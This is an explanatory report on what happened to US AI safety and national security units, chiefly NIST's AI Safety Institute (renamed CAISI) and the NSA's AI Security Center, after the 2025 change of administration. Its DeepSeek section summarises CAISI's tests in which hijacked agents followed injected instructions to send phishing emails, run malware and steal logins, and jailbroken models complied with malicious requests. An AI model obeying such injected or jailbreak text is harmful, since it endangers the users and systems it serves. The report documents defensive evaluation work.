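# What happened to US civilian and national security AI units after the 2025 change of administration

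## The claim, the bodies compared and the rules of the 2025 cuts

By January 2025 several US government offices dealt with advanced artificial intelligence. The AI Safety Institute, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, tested new AI models for dangerous abilities. Other offices belonged to the military and the intelligence agencies, and their work ranged from protecting AI systems against attack to supplying them to the armed forces. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI and froze federal civilian hiring. Over the year the federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth, a net loss of 219,000 people, according to the American University School of Public Affairs' *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce*.

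The US government's AI offices fared differently after the 2025 change of administration. One possible explanation is that national security status protects an office from politics in a way that civilian safety work does not.

### Who makes the claim

Few people state that claim outright. It is usually implied by a passing comparison or a proposal to reorganize. The nearest published version is in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The Center looked at agencies that Trump had just made jointly responsible for classified tests of AI models. It reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence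 and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks, had "largely been spared from steep cuts" but had gone through a politically motivated purge of its leaders. The staff losses support the claim, but the leadership losses count against it. The comparison is also imperfect because CISA has a security mission too.

The assumption is clearer in the 2026 argument over who should test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Some officials wanted to route the tests through the NSA, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2, a local television station. Others answered that only the civilian institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. Some lawmakers considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to *Making CAISI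 the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Their reasons, though, were about mission and expertise. The Commerce Department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with safety, while the Energy Department has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. For political protection, the article proposed that Congress write CAISI's role into law.

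Someone who finds the claim plausible could still point to bipartisan support, secrecy, legal status or large budgets. These reasons are not equally strong, so they are worth considering separately.

Bipartisan support does little to distinguish the civilian bodies from the national security ones, because the AI Safety Institute had it too. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that Republicans and Democrats alike viewed the institute as important. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, recounts that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, had urged Congress to keep it. But the institute's name was unwelcome in a White House whose thinking on AI, as Axios (2025) described it in February 2025, was driven by innovation, national security and competition, with safety falling out of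 favor. Dean Ball, a policy writer who wanted to preserve the institute, attributed this in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* to the Biden administration's broad use of the term "AI safety". He argued that stretching it to cover everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to catastrophic risk had made the whole subject polarizing, even though the institute's own staff mostly cared about catastrophes. If Ball is right, the word "security" may have given the security agencies some protection, so they had less need to defend themselves.

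The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. An office that publishes nothing gives its opponents little to attack, but it can also lose staff and money without outsiders noticing. A lack of reported cuts is therefore weak evidence that an office was spared.

Statutory backing is the strongest of these arguments in theory, because Trump's February 2025 layoffs order prioritized layoffs at offices without a statutory mandate. But both civilian and national security offices can have or lack such a mandate. In one British case, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, moving it toward national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance regimes, still rates the institute's resilience as "strained", because it has no basis in legislation and politicians had already changed its scope.

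Dismissing a few dozen AI specialists would save the Pentagon almost nothing, which might let a small unit there escape notice. Dismissing the AI Safety Institute's staff would also have saved almost nothing, but the institute was still on the lists of planned dismissals.

### What counts as political insulation

Political insulation is the degree to which a body keeps its existence, mandate, leaders, staff, money and freedom to report when the people in power change or disapprove of it. The seven things to check are these six and the body's name, which serves as a warning sign.

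| Indicator | Question to put to the record |
|---|---|
| Survival | Does the body still exist as a distinct unit? |
| Name | Did those in power rename it, and did they drop a word they disliked? |
| Mandate | Does it still have the same work, and the authority to do it? |
| Leadership | Did its leaders leave on their own schedule, or did politicians remove them or leave the post empty? |
| Staff | How many people left, and how freely did they choose to? |
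| Money | Did its budget hold, both in what the president requested and in what Congress provided? |
| Freedom to publish | Can it still release findings that the administration would rather not see? |

Name and mandate need separate rows because a change of name may or may not come with a change of mandate. Two papers disagree about the British institute's renaming. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes it as a change of message, perhaps to please Washington, that left the institute's fundamental objectives unchanged. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats it as a real narrowing of the mandate that excluded civil society's concerns. Only the institute's work after the renaming could show which reading is right.

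A body's insulation can be seen only when someone with power wants to harm it. If an agency grows because the president likes it, its growth is evidence of his favor, which he can withdraw. Favor explains much of what happened in 2025. The American University School of Public Affairs found the deepest cuts at agencies that Trump's circle regarded as hostile, such as the foreign aid agency USAID, which was cut by 92%. The Department of Homeland Security lost 1%, and within it Immigration and Customs Enforcement reportedly more than doubled. The intelligence agencies are an unusually good test of insulation because they have national security status, yet Trump has accused them for years of working against him.

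### The bodies on 20 January 2025

The AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, including the institute's staff, according to Fortune (2025). The institute tested models and wrote guidelines but had no power to regulate. It had access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements with them. Much of this work already concerned national security. In late 2024 the institute set up a taskforce to test AI for national security risks, with experts from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the NSA (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*).

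The NSA's counterpart was the AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then NSA director, announced it in September 2023 as a "focal point" that would consolidate the agency's AI work inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. It helps military suppliers and operators of national security systems adopt AI securely. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and keeps the size of its workforce secret.

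The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) promoted and supplied AI and data tools across the military. The Pentagon formed it in 2022 from several older offices. Its work suited the goals of any administration that wanted more AI sooner.

The Pentagon test office (officially the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation) independently checks whether weapons and other military systems work. Increasingly, those systems contain AI. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would check the systems.

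CISA defends civilian federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure protect theirs. Congress established it by law in 2018. It is a civilian agency with a security mission, so its case can show whether that mission alone protected an agency from the 2025 cuts.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and also exists by statute, under a 2004 law. It has the highest security standing of the bodies compared, and the president distrusted it and the other intelligence agencies.

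The National Cyber Director, a White House official who coordinates cybersecurity policy, is relevant here mainly for taking part in the 2026 dispute over testing.

Comparing the AI Safety Institute with the NSA's center alone would prove little, because the two differ in parent agency, secrecy and function. The Pentagon offices help because both are national security bodies under the same Secretary of Defense, but one promotes AI while the other finds fault with military systems. National security status therefore cannot explain any difference in what happened to them.

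### Executive Order 14110 and its rescission

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed NIST to write guidelines and tests for AI, and it required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety results to the government. The order was the policy basis for the AI Safety Institute but did not create it. The Commerce Department set up the institute in November 2023.

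Trump revoked Biden's AI order, then just under fifteen months old, on his first day in office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other Biden actions, on subjects from diversity programs to Arctic drilling. The greater threat to the institute was the order's instruction to two of Trump's economic and domestic policy advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". The institute lost its White House mandate and came under review, but it continued to exist. NIST's voluntary guidance also survived, including its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which predates Biden's order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the general lesson that an executive order does not last as a means of coordination when the administration changes.

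Trump gave his National Security Advisor 45 days to review all of Biden's national security directives and recommend which to rescind, so NSM-25, the October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, outlasted the order on civilian AI. Of the first day's actions, this one best fits the claim, but it offers only modest support. The review could still lead to rescission, and the same list of 78 revocations did reach some security bodies, including Biden's orders of succession for the Department of Homeland Security and for the National Cyber Director's office.

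### How the cuts worked, and whom they exempted

The administration had several ways to shrink the workforce, and the national security exemption differed in each.

The hiring freeze had the firmest exemption for national security. The White House's *Hiring Freeze* (2025), Trump's memorandum of 20 January, barred agencies from filling vacant civilian posts or creating new ones. It exempted military personnel and "positions related to immigration enforcement, national security, or public safety". In April Trump extended the freeze to 15 July and kept these exemptions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). On its face this let the NSA go on hiring while NIST could not, although a NIST post for testing whether models can mount cyberattacks is arguably "related to" national security as well. The Pentagon's leaders could still give up this advantage, and on 28 February the Secretary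 of Defense did so by ordering his own civilian hiring freeze.

The initial rules for probationary employees, set out in Ezell's *Guidance on Probationary Periods, Administrative Leave and Details* (2025), made no exception for national security. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, with less than a year in the competitive service (the ordinary merit system) or less than two years in the excepted service (jobs outside that system). Agencies can dismiss them without the usual right of appeal. In the memo, issued on 20 January, the acting head of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told every agency to list these employees by 24 January and decide promptly whether to keep them. In March, after lawsuits, OPM revised the memo to make clear that agencies had "ultimate decision-making authority" over these dismissals.

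Dismissing probationary employees hit new offices hardest. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that virtually all of the AI Safety Institute's staff were probationary, so mass dismissal would have been an "existential threat" to it. An office that opened in late 2023 and hired from outside was bound to be vulnerable, whatever its mission. The NSA's center was just as new, but the NSA built it from existing AI work and it may have had fewer new hires, though nobody outside the agency can check this.

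The Pentagon joined the cuts on 21 February, when it said it would dismiss about 5,400 probationary civilians, after telling lawmakers of plans that covered roughly 55,000, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Set to Fire 5,400 Staff Next Week of 55,000 at Risk* (2025) reported. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, had been in the building that week and had received lists of probationary employees, CBS News found. The dismissals began on 3 March under *Independent Department of Defense Determination to Terminate Probationary Employees* (2025), a memo by Selnick, the acting personnel chief. He justified them by the need to redirect money toward "lethality", a national security argument for cutting civilian staff.

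Of the national security exemptions from the 2025 cuts, the one for deferred resignation ended fastest. In late January OPM offered federal employees pay until 30 September if they agreed by 6 February to resign. The CIA and other national security agencies were exempt at first, according to ABC News' *CIA offers buyouts to staffers*. By 5 February the exemption had ended, and the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and ODNI had all made their staff similar offers, according to Defense One's *Largest US intelligence agencies press employees to resign* (2025). An NSA spokesperson said the program was available to "eligible" employees "as directed by OPM and DoD", so the decision had come from above the agency. Michigan Public's *Trump offers deferred resignation to national security and intelligence workers* (2025), an NPR report, reported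 that these offers were the first time the downsizing had included the intelligence workforce.

In the rest of the Pentagon the default was reversed, and components had to ask the Secretary of Defense to exempt particular functions or positions, according to guidance from the Department of Defense (2025). Exemption from the deferred resignation program also had a drawback for the employees it covered. Federal News Network's *Agency exemptions to OPM's deferred resignation offer come into focus* (2025) reported that U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services told its employees they could not take the offer at all, which kept staff at the agency but took away their choice.

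Layoffs came last, under the White House's *Executive Order 14210* (2025) of 11 February. Trump told agency heads to prepare large-scale reductions, beginning with offices whose functions were "not mandated by statute or other law". He also gave them 30 days to report which of their components were required by statute and whether any should be eliminated or merged. This put the AI Safety Institute at risk because its duties were not set out in statute. They still weren't in July 2026, according to Transformer.

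This order automatically exempted functions related to public safety, immigration enforcement and law enforcement from the layoffs. National security functions were not automatically exempt, but agency heads "may exempt" positions they consider "necessary to meet national security, homeland security, or public safety responsibilities". A director who wanted to protect an AI unit could therefore do so, and potentially so could the Commerce Secretary, because the wording does not limit this power to defense and intelligence agencies. The exemption offered little protection where the president had installed a new head to shrink the agency.

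Most people who left the government in 2025 were not dismissed outright. OPM counted 24,000 of the year's 322,000 departures as involuntary, according to figures cited by the American University School of Public Affairs. An estimated 150,000 to 200,000 people took deferred resignation, many of them under the implicit threat of later layoffs. Deferred resignation thus accounted for more departures than any other method, and the intelligence agencies had lost their exemption from it within about a week.

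### What the figures count

Almost all the available figures cover parent agencies rather than their AI units, because the units are small, their staffing is often secret or unpublished, and reporters rely on whatever figures they can get. The CIA would not even say how many people had received the resignation offer.

Staff cuts reported for a parent agency can be a very misleading guide to what happens to its AI unit. In February 2025, news that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 people, about 15% of its staff, led Fortune to call NIST's AI Safety Institute "effectively done for". But by late May, Axios reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts and was about to be renamed.

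Estimates of the total cuts vary by source. The Pentagon said it would cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8%. Bertuca's *DOD plans to cut civilian workforce 5%-8% under new Trump efficiency plan* (2025) uses a Government Accountability Office figure of just over 700,000 civilians, which puts the upper end at 56,000 jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon's civilian staff on chopping block* (2025) uses 950,000, which puts it at 76,000. The difference is nearly six times the whole staff of NIST. Counts of dismissals also conflict. OPM counted 7,000 probationary terminations across the government in all of 2025, while the Treasury's inspector general found 7,300 improper ones at the IRS alone. OPM's count is presumably lower because many of those people later got their jobs back.

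A department's total can hide large cuts within it. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by 1% in 2025, but CISA, one of its agencies, had lost a third of its staff by June 2026.

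## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in the same week of autumn 2023 as Executive Order 14110, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for a summit on AI safety. The Department of Commerce (2023) tasked it with leading the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. The institute would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers a place to evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts". That last phrase could cover biased algorithms as well as catastrophes, and Dean Ball later blamed this breadth for polarizing the subject.

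Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, the Department of Commerce reported in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set out the institute's strategy that May in the department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. She listed largely scientific problems, including a lack of standard measures for frontier models and immature methods for testing them. The institute was to test models, write guidelines on evaluating them and reducing their risks, and do its own technical research. Raimondo also planned a network of similar institutes in allied countries. The institute opened an office in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to recruit there.

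The institute could not compel companies to hand over their models, so it needed their consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Access before release is the valuable part of such an agreement because the developer can still fix problems the testers find.

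In November 2024, the institute set up and chaired an interagency taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST listed its founding members as the Defense Department, including the CDAO and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. The work was to cover subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks, and conventional military capabilities.

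Civilian safety work and national security work overlapped in the TRAINS taskforce, where a civilian office led the NSA, the CDAO and CISA in testing AI for security risks. The taskforce also carried out Biden's memorandum NSM-25, so it did not lose its basis when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

### Departures and threatened dismissals in early 2025

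Kelly left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump's inauguration. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that the administration's plans for the institute were unclear. In her farewell post on LinkedIn, Kelly called the institute's future "bright". Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) quoted another passage, in which she said no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. NIST also had no permanent director, as Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body.

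Neither woman appears to have been forced out, but both posts were vacant when the institute most needed someone to speak for it. Days after Kelly left, the administration did not invite the institute's staff to the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that the planned dismissals at NIST covered 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research. Axios described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted", which proved premature. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported the same day that some employees had received verbal notice, but officials had not made a final decision on how many would go.

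Axios could not tell whether the administration targeted the institute's staff because of their work or because probationary employees were the easiest to fire. The make-up of the list points toward the second explanation. It also included postdocs and semiconductor specialists, most of whom had nothing to do with AI safety, but NIST had hired them recently, as it had the institute's staff.

On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the planned number. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and that none were technical staff. Three days later Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the threat to the AI Safety Institute "did not come to fruition".

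It is unclear why the number fell so far. One possible reason is that a federal court in California had just ruled that OPM lacked the authority to order agencies to fire people, as Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported. But the ruling concerned other agencies, and one dismissed employee complained that NIST apparently thought the order did not apply to it.

Another possible reason is the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing in late January, he had praised NIST's AI work and called the agency an "essential hub of knowledge", according to Meyer. He also wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, in which the United States would set standards for the rest of the world to adopt. An office that tested models and wrote guidelines was useful for that plan.

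A basis in law did not protect offices from the March dismissals, because the preference for statutory functions applied only to formal layoffs. Congress had created the CHIPS program by statute in 2022, with the obvious security purpose of bringing chip production back to the United States, yet its offices accounted for more than half of the people dismissed. The AI Safety Institute, which had no statute, seems to have come through with its staff largely intact, although this kind of dismissal was the greatest threat to it.

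Jim Secreto, a Commerce official under Biden, told Axios in February that Trump and Lutnick would do best to keep and expand the technical staff, even if they wanted a different policy. Lutnick's decision in June came close to following his advice to keep the staff.

### The new name and mandate

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. Like the White House, some lawmakers wanted a different name, and they had already backed a bipartisan bill to change it. In February Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had said he would reintroduce legislation to call the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

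The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The charge was odd because the office had no power to regulate anyone, and odder still because he went on to make national security the main measure of the center's work.

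The table compares the tasks he gave CAISI with those that the institute had in 2023 and 2024.

| Task | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Access before and after release, under voluntary agreements | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable" national security risks |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Part of a longer list that included nuclear and radiological risks | Kept, as the three named examples |
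| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security, testing and reducing risks | Kept for security, plus help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Work with other agencies | Chair of TRAINS | Kept, with the intelligence agencies now named as a group |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Develop standards | Dropped from the list |
| Known impacts of AI, and work with civil society | Both on the list | Dropped from the list |
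| Foreign AI systems | Not on the list | Added: abilities, adoption, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with allied safety institutes | Changed: oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek US dominance of standards |

CAISI kept most of the institute's technical work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that guidance, testing and evaluation would continue under an administration that preferred lighter regulation. But the new mandate narrows the focus to "demonstrable" risks, which favors dangers that testers can measure today, such as help with a cyberattack, over longer-term ones, such as people losing control of an AI system. Lutnick also gave CAISI the lead only in "unclassified" evaluations, and officials were still fighting in 2026 over who would lead the classified ones.

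The tasks missing from the press statement were mostly social ones, including authenticating content. In March 2024 Kelly had presented watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic material from real, as a focus of the old institute's work. The missing tasks may have continued quietly, but CAISI's staff could no longer point to an instruction to do them. The statement also described the center as industry's main contact in government and did not mention civil society.

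CAISI's new international task is the hardest to reconcile with the institute's old one. The institute had worked with foreign counterparts on the science of testing, and its results could have supported or undermined regulation. CAISI's staff now had to argue against foreign rules while running tests that might show a need for them. A critic in Tech Policy Press wrote that the center seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration, but thought it naive to pretend that the old institute had not also served American dominance.

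Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in 2026 that the center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were also still in effect. The two companies had renegotiated them with the center to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, which the White House published seven weeks after the renaming.

### What the AI Action Plan asked of CAISI

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the administration's main statement of AI policy, grouped its recommendations under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. CAISI had tasks under all three. *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing, contains the fullest summary.

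CAISI's most important task under the plan was to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan thus restored the nuclear and radiological risks that Lutnick had not mentioned in June. CAISI was also to build lasting evaluation programs with national security agencies and research institutions. It was to work with the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, on three central topics in AI safety research: interpretability (understanding how AI systems produce their outputs), keeping AI under human control, and making it robust against attack.

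CAISI was also to help the Department of Homeland Security defend critical infrastructure and prepare the government to respond to AI incidents. It was to work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to write standards for high-security data centers, and with those agencies and others to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It would advise federal agencies on running their own evaluations and would hold meetings on the subject at least twice a year.

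In an openly political instruction, the White House told CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. According to the copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, CAISI was to publish these evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves officials free to decide which findings the public sees. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, which had remained in place after Biden's order was revoked.

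The plan made CAISI more prominent than the June statement had, but it could not fund the work because only Congress can appropriate money.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Private benchmarks are useful because developers are less likely to have trained their models on the questions.

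The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, on almost all of the 13 performance benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. DeepSeek had no clear cost advantage either, since one American model performed about as well as V3.1 for 35% less on average.

The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools, by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards,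 R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The hijacking and jailbreaking tests are good evidence that, after the renaming, the center could still do the kind of serious technical work the old institute existed for. They show little about its independence, because nobody in power had a reason to suppress the findings. The White House had asked for evaluations of Chinese models, and the results pleased the administration. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The second conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested models from only one foreign developer.

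A later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, produced less favorable results for Lutnick. NIST reported that the model trailed leading American models on cyber and software engineering tasks but was more capable than earlier open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's staff were apparently still free to publish mixed results about a Chinese model. Publishing equally unwelcome results about an American model would be a harder test of that freedom.

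### Staff and money

Few figures are available for the center itself. The clearest is from November 2026, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its allocation at $10 million a year. That was about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, which implies roughly $80 million for the British body, in a country with far fewer frontier developers. The report also mentioned departures from the center but gave no number. Without a comparable figure for 2024, it is unclear whether the administration cut the center's budget.

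Staff losses are better documented for NIST as a whole. By early 2026 the agency had lost more than 700 positions, about a fifth, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is about twice the rate for the federal civilian workforce in 2025. Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, attributed the losses to resignations and other voluntary departures. The 73 dismissals of March 2025, which drew much of the attention, equal only about a tenth of the losses.

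Stine's laboratory had 289 people after losing about 89, or nearly a quarter. CAISI is a separate unit, but Lutnick had told it to rely on this laboratory for help with voluntary standards, so the losses probably affected CAISI's work too. Congress was also considering a spending bill that would cut $13 million from NIST's laboratories, more than CAISI's yearly allocation. Stine called these "relatively good numbers" compared with other proposals he had seen.

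NIST lost staff in 2025 even in its security work. The laboratory checks the encryption in products that federal agencies buy, and the 30 most recent checks had taken an average of 348 days. David Hawes, who manages the program, said his team had shortened its backlog "in spite of the loss" of staff and would have been much further ahead without it. AI work may have fared better, since Stine said the agency would put its remaining resources into critical emerging technologies and the administration's priorities.

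Even with its staff intact, CAISI had little capacity for the work the White House wanted. The Action Plan gave it about a dozen tasks, and several, such as evaluating frontier models for weapons risks, are ongoing because companies keep releasing new models. The plan recommended recruiting top AI researchers to CAISI, but with $10 million it cannot hire many of them at the salaries AI companies pay, and it also has to pay for the computing power for testing.

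### Gutted or saved?

Some observers thought the renaming ended the institute's original purpose. Carvao (2025), writing in July, saw it as a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. His claim about accountability is better supported, since the center's mandate no longer mentioned civil society or the known harms of AI, and the evaluations that the White House asked it to publish were of Chinese models. His claim about long-term risks is weaker, at least after the Action Plan, in which the White House asked for work on interpretability and on keeping AI under human control.

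The law firm Steptoe took the opposite view of the plan, asking whether it was "AI safety by another name". Steptoe noted that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety" but includes many of the field's concerns, usually linking them to national security. The center's later record fits this reading. It went on testing models and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely, although, as Axios recalled in 2026, many people had expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI.

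The security language that came with the institute's rebranding probably did not save it, because the danger of mass dismissals had passed by early March 2025 and Lutnick did not announce the new name and mandate until June. Earlier appeals to national security may have helped. The institute was already doing national security work through TRAINS, and its defenders stressed this in February. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that without the institute the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts to NIST "a gift to China". It is not known whether these arguments persuaded anyone in the administration. NIST's decision to spare technical staff, Lutnick's interest in standards and the companies' support for the institute could explain its survival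 just as well.

Security language better explains which parts of the mandate survived. The center kept its work on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but its mandate no longer listed tasks without a clear link to security, such as authenticating content. The administration also cared about the risks that remained, so this work may have survived because the administration approved of it more than because security language protected it. Lutnick had rewritten the mandate by announcement, without a vote in Congress, and he or a successor could remove the security tasks in the same way.

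## The National Security Agency and its AI Security Center

The NSA's AI Security Center was founded about a month before the AI Safety Institute. After the new administration took office in January 2025, nobody tried to close the center or dismiss its staff, as far as is publicly known. However, Trump fired the NSA's director in April 2025, and the agency then went almost a year without a permanent one.

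### Protecting AI systems and testing them

*AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), an article from the Defense Department's news service, reported that General Nakasone set up the center to oversee the development and integration of AI in national security systems. These systems are the government networks that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work.

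The NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which uses the center's 2026 name, defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model can learn the wrong thing if an attacker plants false examples in its training data. It can do the wrong thing if someone hides instructions in a document it reads. Revealing the wrong thing covers leaks of confidential data, and the NSA also counts theft of the model itself as a security failure.

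The AI Safety Institute instead tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, which pose a risk even if nobody has stolen the model or tampered with it. Protecting a model from theft doesn't remove these abilities, and a model without them may still be easy to steal.

If testers find that a model is dangerous, they may delay a product that its developer wants to sell and the White House wants to promote. Advice on guarding training data rarely upsets anyone, so the administration had little reason to interfere with the center, whatever the center's security status.

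In practice the two kinds of work overlap. Clark reports in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* that the center also develops methods for evaluating AI. The NSA was a founding member of the TRAINS taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute chaired. CAISI's attempts to hijack DeepSeek's agents would also count as security work under the NSA's definition.

Much of the center's visible work is written guidance and contact with companies. Its parent, the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, is an unclassified hub where officials and private experts exchange information about hacking threats, often in real time. Darren Turner, the NSA's executive director, said in May 2026 that the hub was working with 1,900 private organizations, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*. He put the hub and the AI Security Center at the forefront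 of the agency's work.

That same month, the center published a typical piece of guidance on securing the Model Context Protocol, a common format AI systems use to exchange messages with other services (NSA, 2026). In October it joined CISA and NIST's center, the former AI Safety Institute, in publishing advice on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation (NSA, 2026).

### The center's record before and after January 2025

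The table lists the main AI security guidance in the NSA's public announcements and advisories. Some of it appeared under the center's name and some under the agency's.

| Date | Subject | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Developing AI systems securely | NSA, CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and others |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems that someone else built | NSA |
| May 2025 | Securing the data used to train and run AI | NSA's AI Security Center, with partners |
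| December 2025 | Adding AI to the technology that runs industrial equipment | NSA, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and others |
| March 2026 | Risks in the AI supply chain | NSA |
| April 2026 | Adopting AI agents carefully | NSA, Australia's cyber agency and others |
| May 2026 | Security of the Model Context Protocol | NSA's AI Security Center |
| September 2026 | Chinese companies' distillation of US models (training their own models on the outputs of American ones) | NSA, FBI and CISA |
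| October 2026 | Handling incidents in AI training and evaluation | NSA's AI Security Center, NIST's center, CISA and others |

The center released two documents in the sixteen months before Trump's inauguration and seven in the twenty-one months after it. These counts are rough because the agency's feed of AI news omits some documents, such as the March 2026 guidance, which appears only in its list of advisories. The counts don't prove that the center sped up, but they are good evidence that the change of administration didn't stop it from publishing. The May 2025 guidance on data security came out seven weeks after Trump fired the NSA's director.

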